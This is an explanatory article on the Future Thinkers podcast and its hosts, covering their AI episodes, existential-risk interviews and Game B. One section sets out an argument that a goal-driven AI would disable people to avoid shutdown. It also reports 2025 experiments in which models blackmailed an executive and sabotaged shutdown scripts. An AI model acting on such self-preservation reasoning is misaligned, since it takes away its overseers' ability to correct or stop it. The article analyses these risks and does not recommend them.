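# Euvie Ivanova and the Future Thinkers Podcast

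## How Ivanova and Gilliland started the podcast

Euvie Ivanova is a Russian-born Canadian media producer. She and Mike Gilliland host Future Thinkers, a podcast about technology, society and consciousness that they started in December 2013. Over more than 130 episodes, they moved from artificial intelligence and life extension to interviews on how civilisation might fail. They then turned to courses on self-development and, from 2020, to building a village in British Columbia.

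Four terms recur in their work. An existential risk is one that could end the human species. Sensemaking means working out, alone or with others, what is true and what is worth doing. Game B is a proposed society that would replace the present competitive one, which Game B's advocates call Game A. The liminal web is Joe Lightfoot's 2021 name for a loose network of podcasters, writers and community builders who care about sensemaking and cultural change.

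The podcast is notable partly for its guests, who include Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, the economist Robin Hanson and the psychologist Jordan Peterson. It is also an unusually long public record of two people without technical training forming views on AI and collapse. Its reach is harder to judge. Bates, in *Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland on Shadow Work, No Self, and Sovereignty*, put the downloads at 3.5 million, but he is a friend of both hosts and gave no source. Future Thinkers' press page, *What people are saying*, lists the show's inclusion in BBC Future's selection of podcasts and a Forbes list of technology shows.

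### Vancouver, Thailand and a microphone

Ivanova and Gilliland write in *What is Future Thinkers?* that Ivanova grew up in a small town in Russia during perestroika, the Soviet reforms of the later 1980s, and moved to Canada as a teenager. She studied psychology at the University of British Columbia and the University of Copenhagen, then worked for more than fifteen years in media and online marketing. Gilliland grew up in Western Canada, studied audio and video production at the Art Institute of Vancouver and started several companies. In *10 Things I like about Lisbon*, a piece for the company Surf Office, Ivanova adds that she was a photographer for many years and worked in Vancouver's film and fashion industries.

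From 2012 to 2020 the two were digital nomads, earning their living online while moving from country to country. Gilliland told the story in episode 68. He had a day job in Vancouver and could not see how to grow a business alongside it in such an expensive city. Tim Ferriss's book *The 4-Hour Workweek* persuaded him that he could do it from somewhere cheaper. He and Ivanova set up a web design business, found one client, sold most of what they owned and bought one-way tickets to Thailand. Ivanova says they left in December 2012. They spent the next two and a half years in Thailand, Vietnam and Bali. After a summer in France and Portugal in 2015, they settled for a time in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. By then they ran a marketing agency, Giant Supernova, and owned shares in several online shops.

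These businesses made the podcast possible. As their income steadied, they hired people and delegated work, and Gilliland used the free hours to read. He said in episode 68 that neither of them needed a part-time job to keep the show going. Ivanova put more weight on how moving had changed her thinking. Emigrating from Russia had upset her idea of what was normal, and leaving Canada upset it again. After that, she began to suspect unexamined assumptions everywhere. This habit is useful for an interviewer, but it can also mislead, because some common fears are well founded. The podcast's first episode addressed one of the most common fears.

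The show began with conversations Ivanova and Gilliland were already having about the future, technology and spirituality. They write that one day in December 2013 they decided to record and publish these talks, hoping to attract people who thought as they did. The podcast host's archive, Future Thinkers (2014), however, lists episode 1 under 11 February 2014 and episodes 2 to 4 under the following day. Most likely, they recorded over the winter and uploaded a batch in February. Episode 4 is consistent with this, since it discusses the "recently released" film *Her*, which reached most American cinemas in January 2014.

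### Terminator or Buddha

Episode 1 is titled "Technology, Spirituality, and Artificial Intelligence". This account of it is based on Gilliland and Ivanova's show notes, a brief outline that gives their topics and a few of their claims but little of their reasoning. In the notes, they warn that the show "isn't a hard science podcast". They begin with the films *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, which they think reflect a widespread fear that AI will get out of control, and ask whether an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person, would behave more like Terminator or Buddha.

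Their answer leans towards Buddha. They write that an AI will not have the vulnerabilities, fears or desires of mortals, though in the list of topics they write "may not". They also propose that meditation could give insight into how an AI thinks. The rest of the episode was about radical life extension. It covered research on telomeres (the protective chromosome caps that shorten as cells divide), studies of animals that seem not to age, and why so many people dislike the idea of living forever.

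A short video, the first in a series called *Deep Breath*, explains the Buddha comparison more clearly. Future Thinkers published a transcript, but it is undated and doesn't name the speaker, so the words can be attributed only to the show, not to Ivanova or Gilliland in particular. The speaker says that violence, addiction and fear come with a human body and an ego shaped by evolution. An AI would have the top levels of the brain "minus the lizard brain", and because it would exist in many backed-up copies, it would not fear death as people do. People who imagine such a machine describe it as formless and present everywhere, which the speaker finds similar to accounts of deep meditation. The speaker concludes that anyone who wants to know what being an AI is like should meditate, and that the next Buddha might be an AI if people could also teach it mental control and a sense of how everyone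 is connected.

That last step is hard to reconcile with the first, because an AI that was serene simply for lack of a body wouldn't need to be taught serenity. If it does need teaching, a bodiless AI could turn out not to be serene, and the outcome depends on how it is taught, which the speaker doesn't discuss. The "lizard brain" is also weak support. Neuroscientists have largely abandoned the model it comes from, in which the brain is a stack of layers with a reptilian one at the bottom, and in any case an AI is not a human brain with some parts removed.

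Ivanova first encountered meditation in a karate class at thirteen. She returned to it in her mid-twenties and went on two seven-day silent retreats on the Thai island of Koh Samui. She credits meditation with ending most of her mental chatter. That may be why the hosts saw a mind without chatter as benign, although it is unclear from the notes which of them thought of the comparison.

### A listener's objection

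A listener who signed himself Frank left a long, courteous comment under the episode, and Gilliland and Ivanova kept it on the page. He summarised the hosts as saying that AI would be no danger to humanity because it has no body or human-like emotions, and that its highest goal might be to gain knowledge. Both points are his paraphrase, and the first is blunter than anything in the show notes.

Frank first replied that some AIs might well have robot bodies and something like emotions, but he argued that even an AI with neither could have a reason to disable people. If its single goal were the harmless one of gaining knowledge, it would make plans to serve that goal. It could learn nothing more once it stopped running, so staying in operation would become a subgoal, "only one easy step away" from the original. If it judged that people might switch it off, it would have a reason to disable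 them first. Frank added that human beings had exterminated other species and indigenous peoples without mercy, so a machine reading history would find grounds to think them dangerous.

Suppose the AI expects to gain an amount of knowledge *K* if it keeps running, puts the chance that people will switch it off at *p*, and expects to lose *c* by moving against them. If the move would end the threat, the AI expects to come out ahead whenever *pK* is greater than *c*. This calculation doesn't involve fear or anger. When *K* is very large, even a small *p* matters. But an AI that needs people to keep its power stations running has a high *c*, which gives it a reason to leave them in peace, at least for as long as it needs them.

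Researchers had already published the argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took care to prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same few means, such as continued existence, more resources and protection of their goals from change. Frank's comment has no exact date, and it is unclear whether he had read Omohundro or Bostrom.

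Bostrom's version also covers the backups in the video. He grants that a software agent that can copy itself need not care much about any particular copy. But it has reason to protect its goal, which is still threatened by people who can delete every copy or rewrite the goal. So the video's speaker could be right that an AI would not fear death but wrong to find this reassuring.

The argument applies only to an AI that plans well ahead in pursuit of a goal and counts being switched off as a loss. It doesn't apply to a program that answers one question and halts, or to an AI whose makers had managed to leave it indifferent to shutdown. Frank concluded only that making AI safe will be hard because subgoals are hard to foresee, and humanity's record with nuclear energy gave him little confidence.

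He also wrote, almost in passing, that intelligence does not require consciousness. This weakens the meditation analogy as much as his other points weaken the optimism. If a machine can plan and act without inner experience, nothing a person feels in meditation need resemble what goes on inside it.

Neither host answered him there. The other two comments also came from listeners, one of whom also disagreed with the episode. She argued that people build AI from within the limits of their own evolution, so it will magnify human faults as well as strengths. Daniel Schmachtenberger later gave a fuller account of AI risk as a guest on the show.

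Experiments in 2025 produced behaviour much like what Frank described, though in contrived settings. Anthropic reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that models from several developers, given access to a fictional company's email, often blackmailed an executive who was about to replace them. Palisade Research found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a task, one of them in as many as 97% of runs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the models stopped resisting in Palisade's original set-up once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, which suggests that unclear instructions explain at least part of the resistance.

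### The other early episodes and the first guest

The notes to episode 2 are the earliest text on the site that is clearly Ivanova's, because she wrote them in the first person. She recalls that her schools in Russia and Canada treated art and music as the least important subjects and pushed mathematics and science as the way to a career. As an adult she came to think this was backwards, since the most successful people she knew were making things. She and Gilliland went on to discuss creativity as the possible meaning of life, and the technological singularity, the supposed point at which technology advances too fast for people to follow. They asked whether humans would merge with AI and what part nanotechnology might play.

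The hosts' guide was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularized the singularity. But the resources listed with the episode also include *Friendship is Optimal*, a piece of *My Little Pony* fan fiction about a superintelligence built to satisfy human values "through friendship and ponies". The superintelligence is kind to everyone, fears nothing, and takes the world apart to carry out its instructions. The story's point is close to Frank's, and one of the hosts had evidently come across it, whatever they said about it on air.

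In episode 4 they reviewed *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system. According to the notes from Future Thinkers, they asked whether future AIs will have human values, how far a machine can love, and whether AIs that talk to one another would merge into one. A listener complained that they were imagining AI as "both very smart and kinda dumb", because a superior intelligence would foresee and avoid any trouble that two podcasters could think of. He had a point about blunders, but his objection does not apply to Frank's case, in which the AI foresees everything and people come to harm because of what it is trying to do.

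Ivanova and Gilliland recorded the first six episodes without guests. Their first guest, in episode 7, was Jesse Lawler, a programmer with a podcast about cognition-enhancing drugs, whom they met in Ho Chi Minh City, where they were living at the time. They probably recorded the episode in spring 2014, because Gilliland mentions a recent episode of the television series *Cosmos*, about dog breeding, that aired that March.

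The Future Thinkers transcript shows how Ivanova handled disagreement at this stage. When Gilliland looked forward to screens in contact lenses and brain-to-brain links, Lawler said the idea scared him because whoever controlled such a system could filter what people saw. Ivanova replied that brains already filter what people see, according to their experience and beliefs. Lawler agreed, but said that differences in how people see red are random, whereas a company such as Google would be choosing for everybody. Gilliland called this a good point, and Ivanova added that advertisers would want to be involved.

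After that, guests appeared regularly. Future Thinkers' episode list includes Nikola Danaylov, host of a podcast on the singularity, in episode 10; Zoltan Istvan, who was running for US president for his Transhumanist Party, in episode 15; and Buterin in episode 16. In episode 23, the hosts asked Phil Torres about the biggest existential risks to humanity.

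## The interviews on existential risk

The podcast's first interview on existential risk was with Phil Torres in 2016. Ivanova and Gilliland returned to the subject at length in October 2017, when they interviewed Daniel Schmachtenberger, a co-founder of the supplement company Neurohacker Collective. The list of episodes only partly supports the common account that Schmachtenberger's interviews turned Future Thinkers from self-improvement and psychedelics to existential risk and the design of civilisations.

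### What the episodes were about

The table sorts three runs of episodes by main subject, as judged from their titles and descriptions on the Future Thinkers website. The site doesn't list episodes 18 and 19, so their descriptions come from the podcast feed.

| Main subject | Episodes 1–20 | Episodes 50–70 | Episodes 95–110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, space and future technology | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Society, money and politics | 5 | 6 | 3 |
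| Self-development, mind and spirituality | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Psychedelics | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Existential risk, collapse and new forms of civilisation | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Other (work, education, the hosts' own plans) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 21 | 16 |

The show began with technology. Half of its first twenty episodes were about AI, the singularity, the Fermi paradox (why nobody has found alien civilisations if they are likely to exist) and similar subjects. Only two were mainly about the mind, one on prejudice and one on consciousness. Risk had appeared by the middle episodes, as is usually said, but it didn't displace self-development, which grew from a tenth of the early episodes to a third and then half of later ones. The podcast released an episode on the Warrior (Future Thinkers, 2018), part of a series on Jungian archetypes, on 30 November 2018, after Schmachtenberger's longest interview on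 risk.

Some episodes fit more than one row. Episodes 62 and 63, with Jordan Greenhall, cover both how to learn and how to design a new civilisation, and the table lists them under civilisation. Moving them to self-development would make that row even larger and leave three risk episodes in the middle run.

The podcast took up psychedelics later than the usual description implies. Zoltan Istvan touched on them in episode 15, in April 2015, but the first episodes devoted to them were 21 and 22. The Gilliland and Ivanova listing, *Future Thinkers*, dates episode 20 to 13 January 2016, so both came out after that. The Torres interview followed as episode 23. The usual description may have come from listeners who joined then and heard two episodes on psychedelics followed by one on existential risk. The hosts continued to cover psychedelics after they took up existential risk. The comedian Duncan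 Trussell discussed both subjects in the episodes that Future Thinkers (2017) released on 10 and 20 January 2017. Episodes 39 and 40 returned to psychedelics later that year, and episodes 60 and 61, released in about August 2018, covered the plant brew ayahuasca.

The guests on the risk interviews also came from a small circle. Greenhall worked with Schmachtenberger at Neurohacker Collective, and one or the other appears in all five episodes in the middle run's risk row. In their notes to Schmachtenberger's risk interviews, the hosts offered listeners a 10% discount on the company's supplement, Qualia, which later sponsored episodes of the show. These commercial ties gave the hosts reasons to be friendly to him, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

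### Schmachtenberger's first risk interview

Schmachtenberger had been on the show three times before Episode 46, which Future Thinkers (2017) released on 16 October 2017. In the first interview, Future Thinkers' *Phase Shifting Humanity*, Ivanova opened by asking him to describe an optimistic future and how to reach it. In Episode 46, Gilliland opened instead by asking for the biggest existential risks.

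According to the Future Thinkers transcript, Schmachtenberger first separated natural risks from human-caused ones. Natural risks include asteroids and solar storms, but human choices affect how bad they would be. A solar storm that burned out electrical circuits would be much worse if it disabled the cooling at nuclear power stations, and engineers could protect those stations in advance. Human-caused risks come from environmental damage, war and new technology, and one can set off another. He said that drought in Syria drove farmers into cities that could not support them, and that this was one of many causes of the war.

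He then turned to technology that multiplies people's power without improving their choices. At first only large states could build nuclear weapons, and they could watch and deter one another. As dangerous technologies get cheaper, smaller groups acquire them, and deterrence gets harder.

Schmachtenberger discussed AI here alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and robotics. People might cause a catastrophe with any of these, on purpose or by accident, and he classed most of the AI risks in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as accidents. He described the danger as a system that feeds its own growth, adapts faster than living things and is incompatible with them. He did not explain how someone would come to build such a system or why they would fail to stop it. He was more interested in what the items on his list had in common than in AI itself.

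A common problem with these risks, he argued, is that people can't work out which matter most. Estimates of how long coral reefs have left varied so widely that ocean acidification might be the most urgent problem in the world or might leave plenty of time. He called this loss of sensemaking "the real existential risk" and blamed it on competition. A company or country that knows something its rivals don't has an advantage, so it gains by hoarding information and spreading falsehoods. Better communications technology then spreads the falsehoods further.

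He traced the competition back to early tribes. A tribe that attacks its neighbours can take their land and tools. Once one tribe does this, the others must arm themselves or lose by default. Small tribes band together against large ones, the large ones do the same, and over time the competing groups become kingdoms, nations and trading blocs with ever stronger weapons. Eventually a war between the strongest would destroy whatever they were fighting over. Win-lose competition then becomes what he calls "omni lose/lose", in which everybody loses.

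Schmachtenberger supported this last step by claiming that the world had hundreds of times the nuclear capacity needed to kill all life on Earth. Neither host questioned the figure, but existing arsenals couldn't kill all life even once, and researchers debate whether a full-scale nuclear war could end the human species. He needed only the weaker claim that nuclear powers can't win a war against each other, which is much easier to defend.

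### What Ivanova asked

Ivanova first singled out the loss of sensemaking as a factor that "a lot of people aren't talking about". Schmachtenberger had mentioned corporate disinformation, and she added outdated schools, research that serves companies and political propaganda. She then asked what tools people have to make these institutions serve the planet rather than private interests.

It was a practical question, and Schmachtenberger answered it mostly by explaining why the institutions fail. For instance, a company can't recoup the cost of testing a herb it can't patent, so it tests a synthetic drug instead. He also said that half the articles in journals like the *Journal of the American Medical Association* turn out within five years to be wrong, misinterpreted or badly done, so reading them is no better than reading tea leaves. That conclusion wouldn't follow even if the figure were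 right, because most untested medical ideas are false, and a journal that was right half the time would be much better than guessing. He came closest to naming a tool more than twenty minutes later, when he suggested that sensors could track air, water, soil and fisheries while AI combined the data. That would help people measure environmental damage, but it would do little about those who profit from hiding it.

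Another of her remarks led him back to AI. He had been describing how a living tree shelters animals, holds soil in place and makes oxygen, while its market value is only the $10,000 its timber will fetch. Ivanova said this sounded like "grey goo", the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler's scenario in which tiny machines turn everything into more of the same stuff. Schmachtenberger agreed and compared capitalism with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI from Bostrom's work that is told to make paperclips and ends up using the whole world as raw material. He argued that capital is similarly used to make more capital, with people as the working parts. Markets are easier to interrupt than the imagined machine, however, because voters can tax and regulate them and buyers can change what they want.

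Gilliland proposed fixing the problem with blockchain tokens that would give a value to a tree's oxygen and other benefits. Schmachtenberger thought this would fail because people would compete for the tokens as they now compete for money. He granted that tokens might help during a transition.

Ivanova then raised human nature. She said that living things are in a sense replicating machines, and that any system people design might fail because of their tendencies, as communism perhaps did. Schmachtenberger replied that communism had been badly designed and that most of what people call human nature is conditioning. He said that a foal can walk within minutes while a baby takes about a year, because humans are born ready to adapt to whatever world they find. He added that some societies have turned children into soldiers, while Buddhist cultures have taught millions of people to avoid harming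 insects.

These examples show how much upbringing matters, but not that billions of people could learn to stop competing, or that they would go on cooperating once a few others found they could gain by cheating. Ivanova's last question came close to this difficulty. She said the people who design economic systems are "not very enlightened", and asked whether anyone could help them wake up in time. Schmachtenberger answered that powerful people would come to see that they too would lose from a collapse, and that in a better system they would have better medicine and technology than they have now. They would give up only being so much better off than everyone else, though for some of them that is the point of having power.

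### The generator functions

Schmachtenberger returned for episodes 57 to 59 in mid-2018, and Ivanova began by asking how his thinking had changed. He now traced human-caused risks to two "generator functions", his term for the few underlying causes he thinks produce most existential risks. The first, according to the Future Thinkers transcript, is win-lose competition multiplied by increasingly powerful technology. The second is industry that takes materials from one place and leaves them as waste in another, so forests and fish run out while plastic and carbon dioxide pile up. A natural forest reuses what dies in it and can recover from a fire, but a water system or power grid can't repair itself. As such systems replace natural ones and come to depend on one another, a failure in one place spreads.

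To see the reasoning behind the first function, suppose people use a fixed share *h* of their total power *P* to harm one another. If *P* keeps doubling, the harm, *hP*, will pass any fixed limit on what the planet can bear, however small *h* is. Cutting *h* from 10% to 1% delays this by only a little more than three doublings. Schmachtenberger wants to end rivalry altogether because reducing it would only postpone reaching that limit.

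However, the calculation assumes that the limit is fixed, and people can raise it. Protecting nuclear power stations from solar storms, his own example, would raise it, as would better vaccines. He called faith in such solutions naive because every side gets the same technology and uses it for every purpose. This is a good reason to expect new dangers, but it doesn't show that attack will always outpace defence.

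His main example of the first function was two tribes beside a forest. Both would like to keep it, but each expects the other to cut it down and use the timber to become stronger. As an illustration with invented numbers, the standing forest is worth 6 to each tribe. If only one tribe cuts it down, that tribe gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both cut, each gets 4. A tribe therefore does better by cutting, whether its neighbour leaves the forest alone (8 instead of 6) or cuts too (4 instead of nothing). So both cut and get 4 each, when they could have had 6. Schmachtenberger calls this a multipolar trap, a situation in which what is best for each party alone is worst for all of them together.

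He thought the race to build AI-guided drones that recognise faces had the same structure. Nobody wants to live in a world full of them, he said, but each country expects the others to break a ban in secret. This was a more specific worry about AI than the one in episode 46. The danger came from governments acting on ordinary fears, and it didn't require a machine to have its own goals.

People do sometimes escape these traps. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented villages in Switzerland and Japan that had managed shared pastures and forests for centuries by watching one another and punishing anyone who took too much. In the example above, a reliable fine of more than 4 would make it better to leave the trees standing, whatever the other tribe did. Fines are harder to apply to AI weapons because software is easier to hide than a felled forest, and no authority governs the strongest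 states.

Schmachtenberger wanted to remove the rivalry itself, and used shopping carts to explain how. A supermarket that serves 10,000 people a month may need only about 220 carts, enough to cover its busiest hour and replace the few being repaired. Nobody minds when another shopper takes one. He wanted to share cars the same way, since he said they stand idle 95% of the time, and then workshops, studios and much else. He argued that people stop competing for possessions when they can use what they need without owning it, and that whatever they make with shared equipment enriches everyone.

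The carts are a less radical example than he suggested, since the supermarket owns them and pays for them out of its sales. Sharing also saves less when everyone wants the same thing at once, as commuters want cars at eight in the morning. And no one can make spare copies of a particular piece of land.

He proposed replacing majority votes on decisions that affect everyone with a search for designs that meet all the important needs. Before voting on a bridge that would harm owls, for example, people would ask whether it could go elsewhere, or whether the one company that needs it could move. He wanted to combine all this in a prototype civilisation, with its own economy, government and culture, that others would copy because it worked better.

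He also changed his mind about incentives. In episode 46 he had wanted an economy that aligned each person's incentives with everybody else's wellbeing. By the end of episode 59 he said this was wrong, because even a good incentive replaces a person's own judgement with somebody else's. He said a good future would have no built-in incentives. Ivanova called this a mind-blower. When he went on to condemn treating people as means to an end, she said that people who try to optimise everything, down to ranking potential partners by value, were some of the unhappiest she had met.

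### Whether a peaceful society could survive

Ivanova herself raised the most serious objection to the prototype at the start of episode 59. She had been reading Carl Jung's account of a visit to a Native American people whom he found serene and at one with their surroundings, but defenceless against Western civilisation. She asked what would stop a warlike civilisation from destroying a new one that wasn't built to win wars.

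Schmachtenberger answered by distinguishing power, the ability to beat others, from strength, the ability not to be beaten, as when a body fights off a virus. Rivals can copy a new weapon or invention and turn it against its makers, but he thought the one advantage they could not misuse was having people who trust one another and share what they know. Companies that hide research from competitors waste effort, so a society without such secrecy would invent more. It could sell its solutions abroad until other countries came to depend on it. If they copied its way of cooperating to catch up, they would become peaceful too.

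This reply conflicts with his own history of war. In episode 46 he had described early tribes whose members cooperated closely to fight other tribes. Soldiers in an army also trust one another and share information to beat outsiders, so aggressors can benefit from cooperation too. He had also said in episode 57 that cultures devoted to the arts, education and healthcare had given their people better lives, but had "all" been murdered by more warlike cultures. A highly inventive society would be a tempting target, and a conqueror could take its medicines and batteries while ignoring its values. Trade might make an attack unprofitable, but the prototype would need a defence until it became that valuable, and he didn't say what.

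Ivanova moved on to ask whether anyone was building such prototypes. Schmachtenberger answered, "Kind of but not really." He said some communities grew food sustainably or had better ways of settling disputes, but they still bought computers from Apple and flew on Boeing aircraft.

### Kevin Kelly's optimism

The hosts aired a very different view in episodes 84 and 85, an interview with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine. They released the first part on 17 January 2019 and the second six days later (Future Thinkers, 2019). The notes to Future Thinkers' *Kevin Kelly What Technology Wants* quote him as saying that AIs will make people better humans. They list topics including new jobs such as "AI whisperer", the AI safety movement, the inconsistency of human ethics, and why history gives grounds for optimism. They also list asking good questions as something only humans can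 do, a claim that is hard to defend now that AI systems propose research questions as well as answer them.

The notes give little of Kelly's reasoning, but he explained much of it to Perell in *Kevin Kelly*, an interview for another podcast. Kelly accepts that people will abuse every powerful technology, and he expects them to abuse AI badly. But he thinks even a harmful invention gives people a new choice, and that having this choice is good in itself, which tips the balance to about 51% good and 49% bad. A gain of one or two per cent a year is almost invisible, but he argues that over centuries it adds up to civilisation.

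He also believes that nobody can predict what a complicated technology will do, and that people learn its benefits and harms by using it and then correct their mistakes. Those who ban a technology, he thinks, lose the chance to steer it. He admires the Amish practice of letting one member of a community try a device while the others watch what happens to him.

Kelly and Schmachtenberger differ in mood, but both prefer having access to things over owning them, and both use "protopian", a word Kelly coined, to describe a future that improves step by step but never becomes perfect. They disagree about whether people will survive their mistakes long enough to learn from them.

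Perell raised with Kelly the worry that technology makes it ever easier for one person to destroy a city like Jerusalem, which builders may spend centuries on. Kelly replied that he had looked for evidence that one person can kill more people than before and had found none. The nineteen hijackers of September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, which he put at very roughly a hundred each. He thought the ratio for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was of the same order once he counted everyone who worked on it. In his view, powerful technologies need many people to cooperate.

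If he is right, one of Schmachtenberger's main premises, that ever smaller groups can do ever greater harm, is weaker than it sounds. But the Manhattan Project's workers were needed to invent the bomb, while a crew of twelve was enough to drop one on Hiroshima. It is more useful to ask how many people it takes to use or copy a weapon that already exists. Past deaths are also a poor guide to an event that could happen only once.

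If the world improves by 1% a year, it will be about 2.7 times better off after a century. If it also runs a 1% risk each year of losing everything, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting that long. On average, the gain and the risk almost cancel out. Kelly's optimism is therefore justified only if the yearly risk of ruin stays well below the yearly gain, and humanity's survival so far can't show whether it does.

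## Sovereignty, Game B and the liminal web

Schmachtenberger had told the hosts that the real existential risk was people's failing ability to work out what is true. Ivanova and Gilliland taught a personal response to that problem, which they called sovereignty. In episode 48, according to the Future Thinkers feed, Jordan Greenhall discussed building sovereignty in chaotic times. The hosts discussed it by themselves in episode 64.

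In *Self Sovereignty with Mike Gilliland and Euvie Ivanova*, Gilliland defined sovereignty as being the exclusive controller of your own mind and life. Ivanova added the capacity to make sense of what is happening and choose accordingly. Her addition matters because a person can be free of everyone's influence and still be wrong about what is happening.

Both traced their interest to school. Gilliland attended about half the time, and people told him to drill for oil, so he taught himself from books and the internet. Ivanova did well, which she came to see as a handicap. She kept trusting the system through university, which she now thinks wasted her time and money.

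She also said that freedom brings responsibility. A sovereign person works out what they can control and doesn't blame a boss, a business partner or the crypto markets when things go wrong. This habit is useful when someone's own decisions caused the failure, but it is harsh on someone who was unlucky. Gilliland admitted that people who work forty or fifty hours a week have little time to think for themselves or develop outside the job.

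### How perception goes wrong

Ivanova said that the brain fills in gaps and is "basically hallucinating" most of what people experience, and that their beliefs then shape what they perceive. She suggested testing a belief by asking how you could verify it, then how you could verify the evidence for it, and so on. In her view, the only belief that remains at the end is "I exist". Gilliland used the same method on the microphone in his hand and couldn't prove that it was real.

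Psychologists agree that the brain fills in gaps, but Ivanova went further and said people can arrange their sensory data any way they want. This undercuts her definition of sovereignty, since nobody can make sense of what is actually happening if every arrangement is equally true. She considered a set of beliefs better if it helped people accomplish their goals, but a comforting falsehood can also do that.

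The hosts gave a more social explanation in episode 97, *Sovereignty vs. Identity* (2019). They used Greenhall's division of sovereignty into perception, sensemaking and agency (the capacity to act on what one has understood). According to the episode notes, too much information easily corrupts sensemaking, and attachment to an identity can take away a person's freedom. Episode 89 covered why people hold on to disproved ideas. Its notes connect this with identity: people who build their sense of self on a political idea or an ethnic group get upset when they think someone is threatening it.

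Ivanova found "a huge freedom in not having an identity", even for a few moments. The hosts also asked how someone without an identity could have sovereignty, a fair question about a teaching meant to give people control over their own minds. They described sovereignty as a continuous process. On that view, it is something a person does, and it doesn't require a fixed self.

Gilliland and Ivanova discussed a harder problem on Daniel Thorson's podcast, Emerge. Their topics included how to diagnose corrupted sensemaking and how to work on sovereignty when you can't trust what you perceive. Someone with poor judgement has to use that same judgement to check it. Gilliland and Ivanova's best exercises get round this by bringing in other people's views.

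### Exercises and courses

Ivanova suggested an exercise from Robert Anton Wilson's book *Prometheus Rising*. A liberal could give up all liberal media for a month and read only the most conservative media. A strict materialist could do the same with mysticism, and a hippy who hates paperwork could try a month of extreme structure. She hoped people would eventually realise that taking sides is stupid. Gilliland liked the exercise but thought people would more likely learn how to destroy their enemies.

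Experiments have given each of them some support. In a study published in 2018, the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an account that reposted opposing views. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. Their method was closer to Wilson's because CNN replaced much of what the viewers usually watched. Many of the viewers moderated their views, but the effects faded once the payments stopped and most went back to their old habits.

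The hosts also recommended reading biographies, spending time alone in nature and meditating. Ivanova had meditated for one to three hours a day for over a year, and Gilliland got his best results from two sessions a day. To explain why meditation works, Ivanova said that most people's brains are about 30% synchronised and that experienced meditators can reach 95%, but she gave no source. Neuroscientists have no such general scale, and too much synchrony can be harmful, as in an epileptic seizure. She also contrasted left-brained with right-brained thinkers, but a 2013 study of more than a thousand brain scans found no sign that people divide that way.

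Shadow work deals with what the psychologist Carl Jung called the shadow, the parts of their personality that people disown. The Future Thinkers hosts discussed shadow work in episode 96 as a framework for listeners to apply to themselves and to society. It is relevant to sovereignty because someone who can't admit they are angry will act on that anger without noticing.

By June 2019 the hosts were selling two courses, one on sovereignty and one on the shadow. Future Thinkers' *A Course In Personal Evolution Part 1* takes about ten weeks, with new modules every two weeks and a thirty-day refund period. It promises the same three capacities that Greenhall had named. The hosts also drew on their weekly calls with students for episode 97.

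Gilliland and Ivanova believed that this work mattered beyond the student. In a video they listed under "Deconstructing Identity" in *Podcast episodes about future society*, they argued that people who identify with their ideas, roles and groups get defensive and so fail to collaborate. Episode 87 connected this concern to collective intelligence, a group's ability to think better than its members could alone. If survival depends on cooperation and defensiveness prevents it, loosening people's identities should make everyone safer.

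That is plausible where people quarrel because they misunderstand each other. But Schmachtenberger's two tribes understood each other well and still had reason to cut down their forest. Even calm, clear-sighted negotiators would need some way to check that the other side was keeping its word. Personal change can help people reach an agreement, but they also need institutions that give them a reason to keep it, and Game B was supposed to provide those institutions.

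### Jim Rutt's Game B

Jim Rutt is a former technology executive who chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. He introduced Game B on the show in episode 105, which Future Thinkers scheduled for September 2019. He used the idea of an attractor, a state that a complex system tends to settle into. Rutt was looking for a "fifth attractor", a new social system that would respect ecological limits and suit human nature. The Future Thinkers notes also list practical questions about collapse, such as how the failure of one system spreads to others and how to make water and electricity supplies more resilient.

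The movement itself had already collapsed once. Rutt told its history in Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, a podcast interview he gave with Greenhall, who by then used the surname Hall. In 2012 Rutt wrote a 64-page paper on what was wrong with society. A small group began flying to Virginia every six weeks to discuss it and founded the Emancipation Party, whose proposals included a basic income. They first saw Game B as a way to draw people into the party, but then decided that no party could change enough by passing laws and made Game B their main project.

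The group had at most a hundred members when it broke up in arguments. Although they wanted to redesign civilisation, Rutt said they had never discussed governance, because they supposed it would emerge. He told everyone to go into "spore mode" and carry the ideas elsewhere, as a fern's spores wait in the ground for better conditions.

Rutt returned in episode 133, which Future Thinkers (2020) released on 8 December 2020. The Future Thinkers notes define Game B as a "social operating system" for at least hundreds of millions of people. It would organise itself without central control, stay stable while evolving, and help people and other living things flourish. This definition describes qualities of a good society but doesn't specify who would own the land or settle disputes.

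He wanted people to begin with ProtoBs, small communities that try out Game B, designed around families with young children. He also discussed liquid democracy and its problems. In this system, people can vote on an issue themselves or give their vote to a delegate they trust. He thought communities must plan for failure.

Planning for failure makes sense. If each ProtoB has a one in ten chance of lasting, and they succeed or fail independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one in twenty will last. But their outcomes won't be independent if their founders all neglect governance, as Rutt's group did. Rutt told Denizen's host that he favoured communities of roughly 150 people, the Dunbar number, which is an estimate of how many stable relationships one person can maintain. Three hundred million people would need two million communities of that size, and Rutt recognised that it was an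 open question how these communities would deal with one another.

He also expected people's motives to change. In *An Invitation to Game B*, on the Team Human podcast, he said that people in Game A compete for status through possessions, but that in Game B status would come from conviviality. People could still compete to be the most convivial, but that would probably use fewer natural resources.

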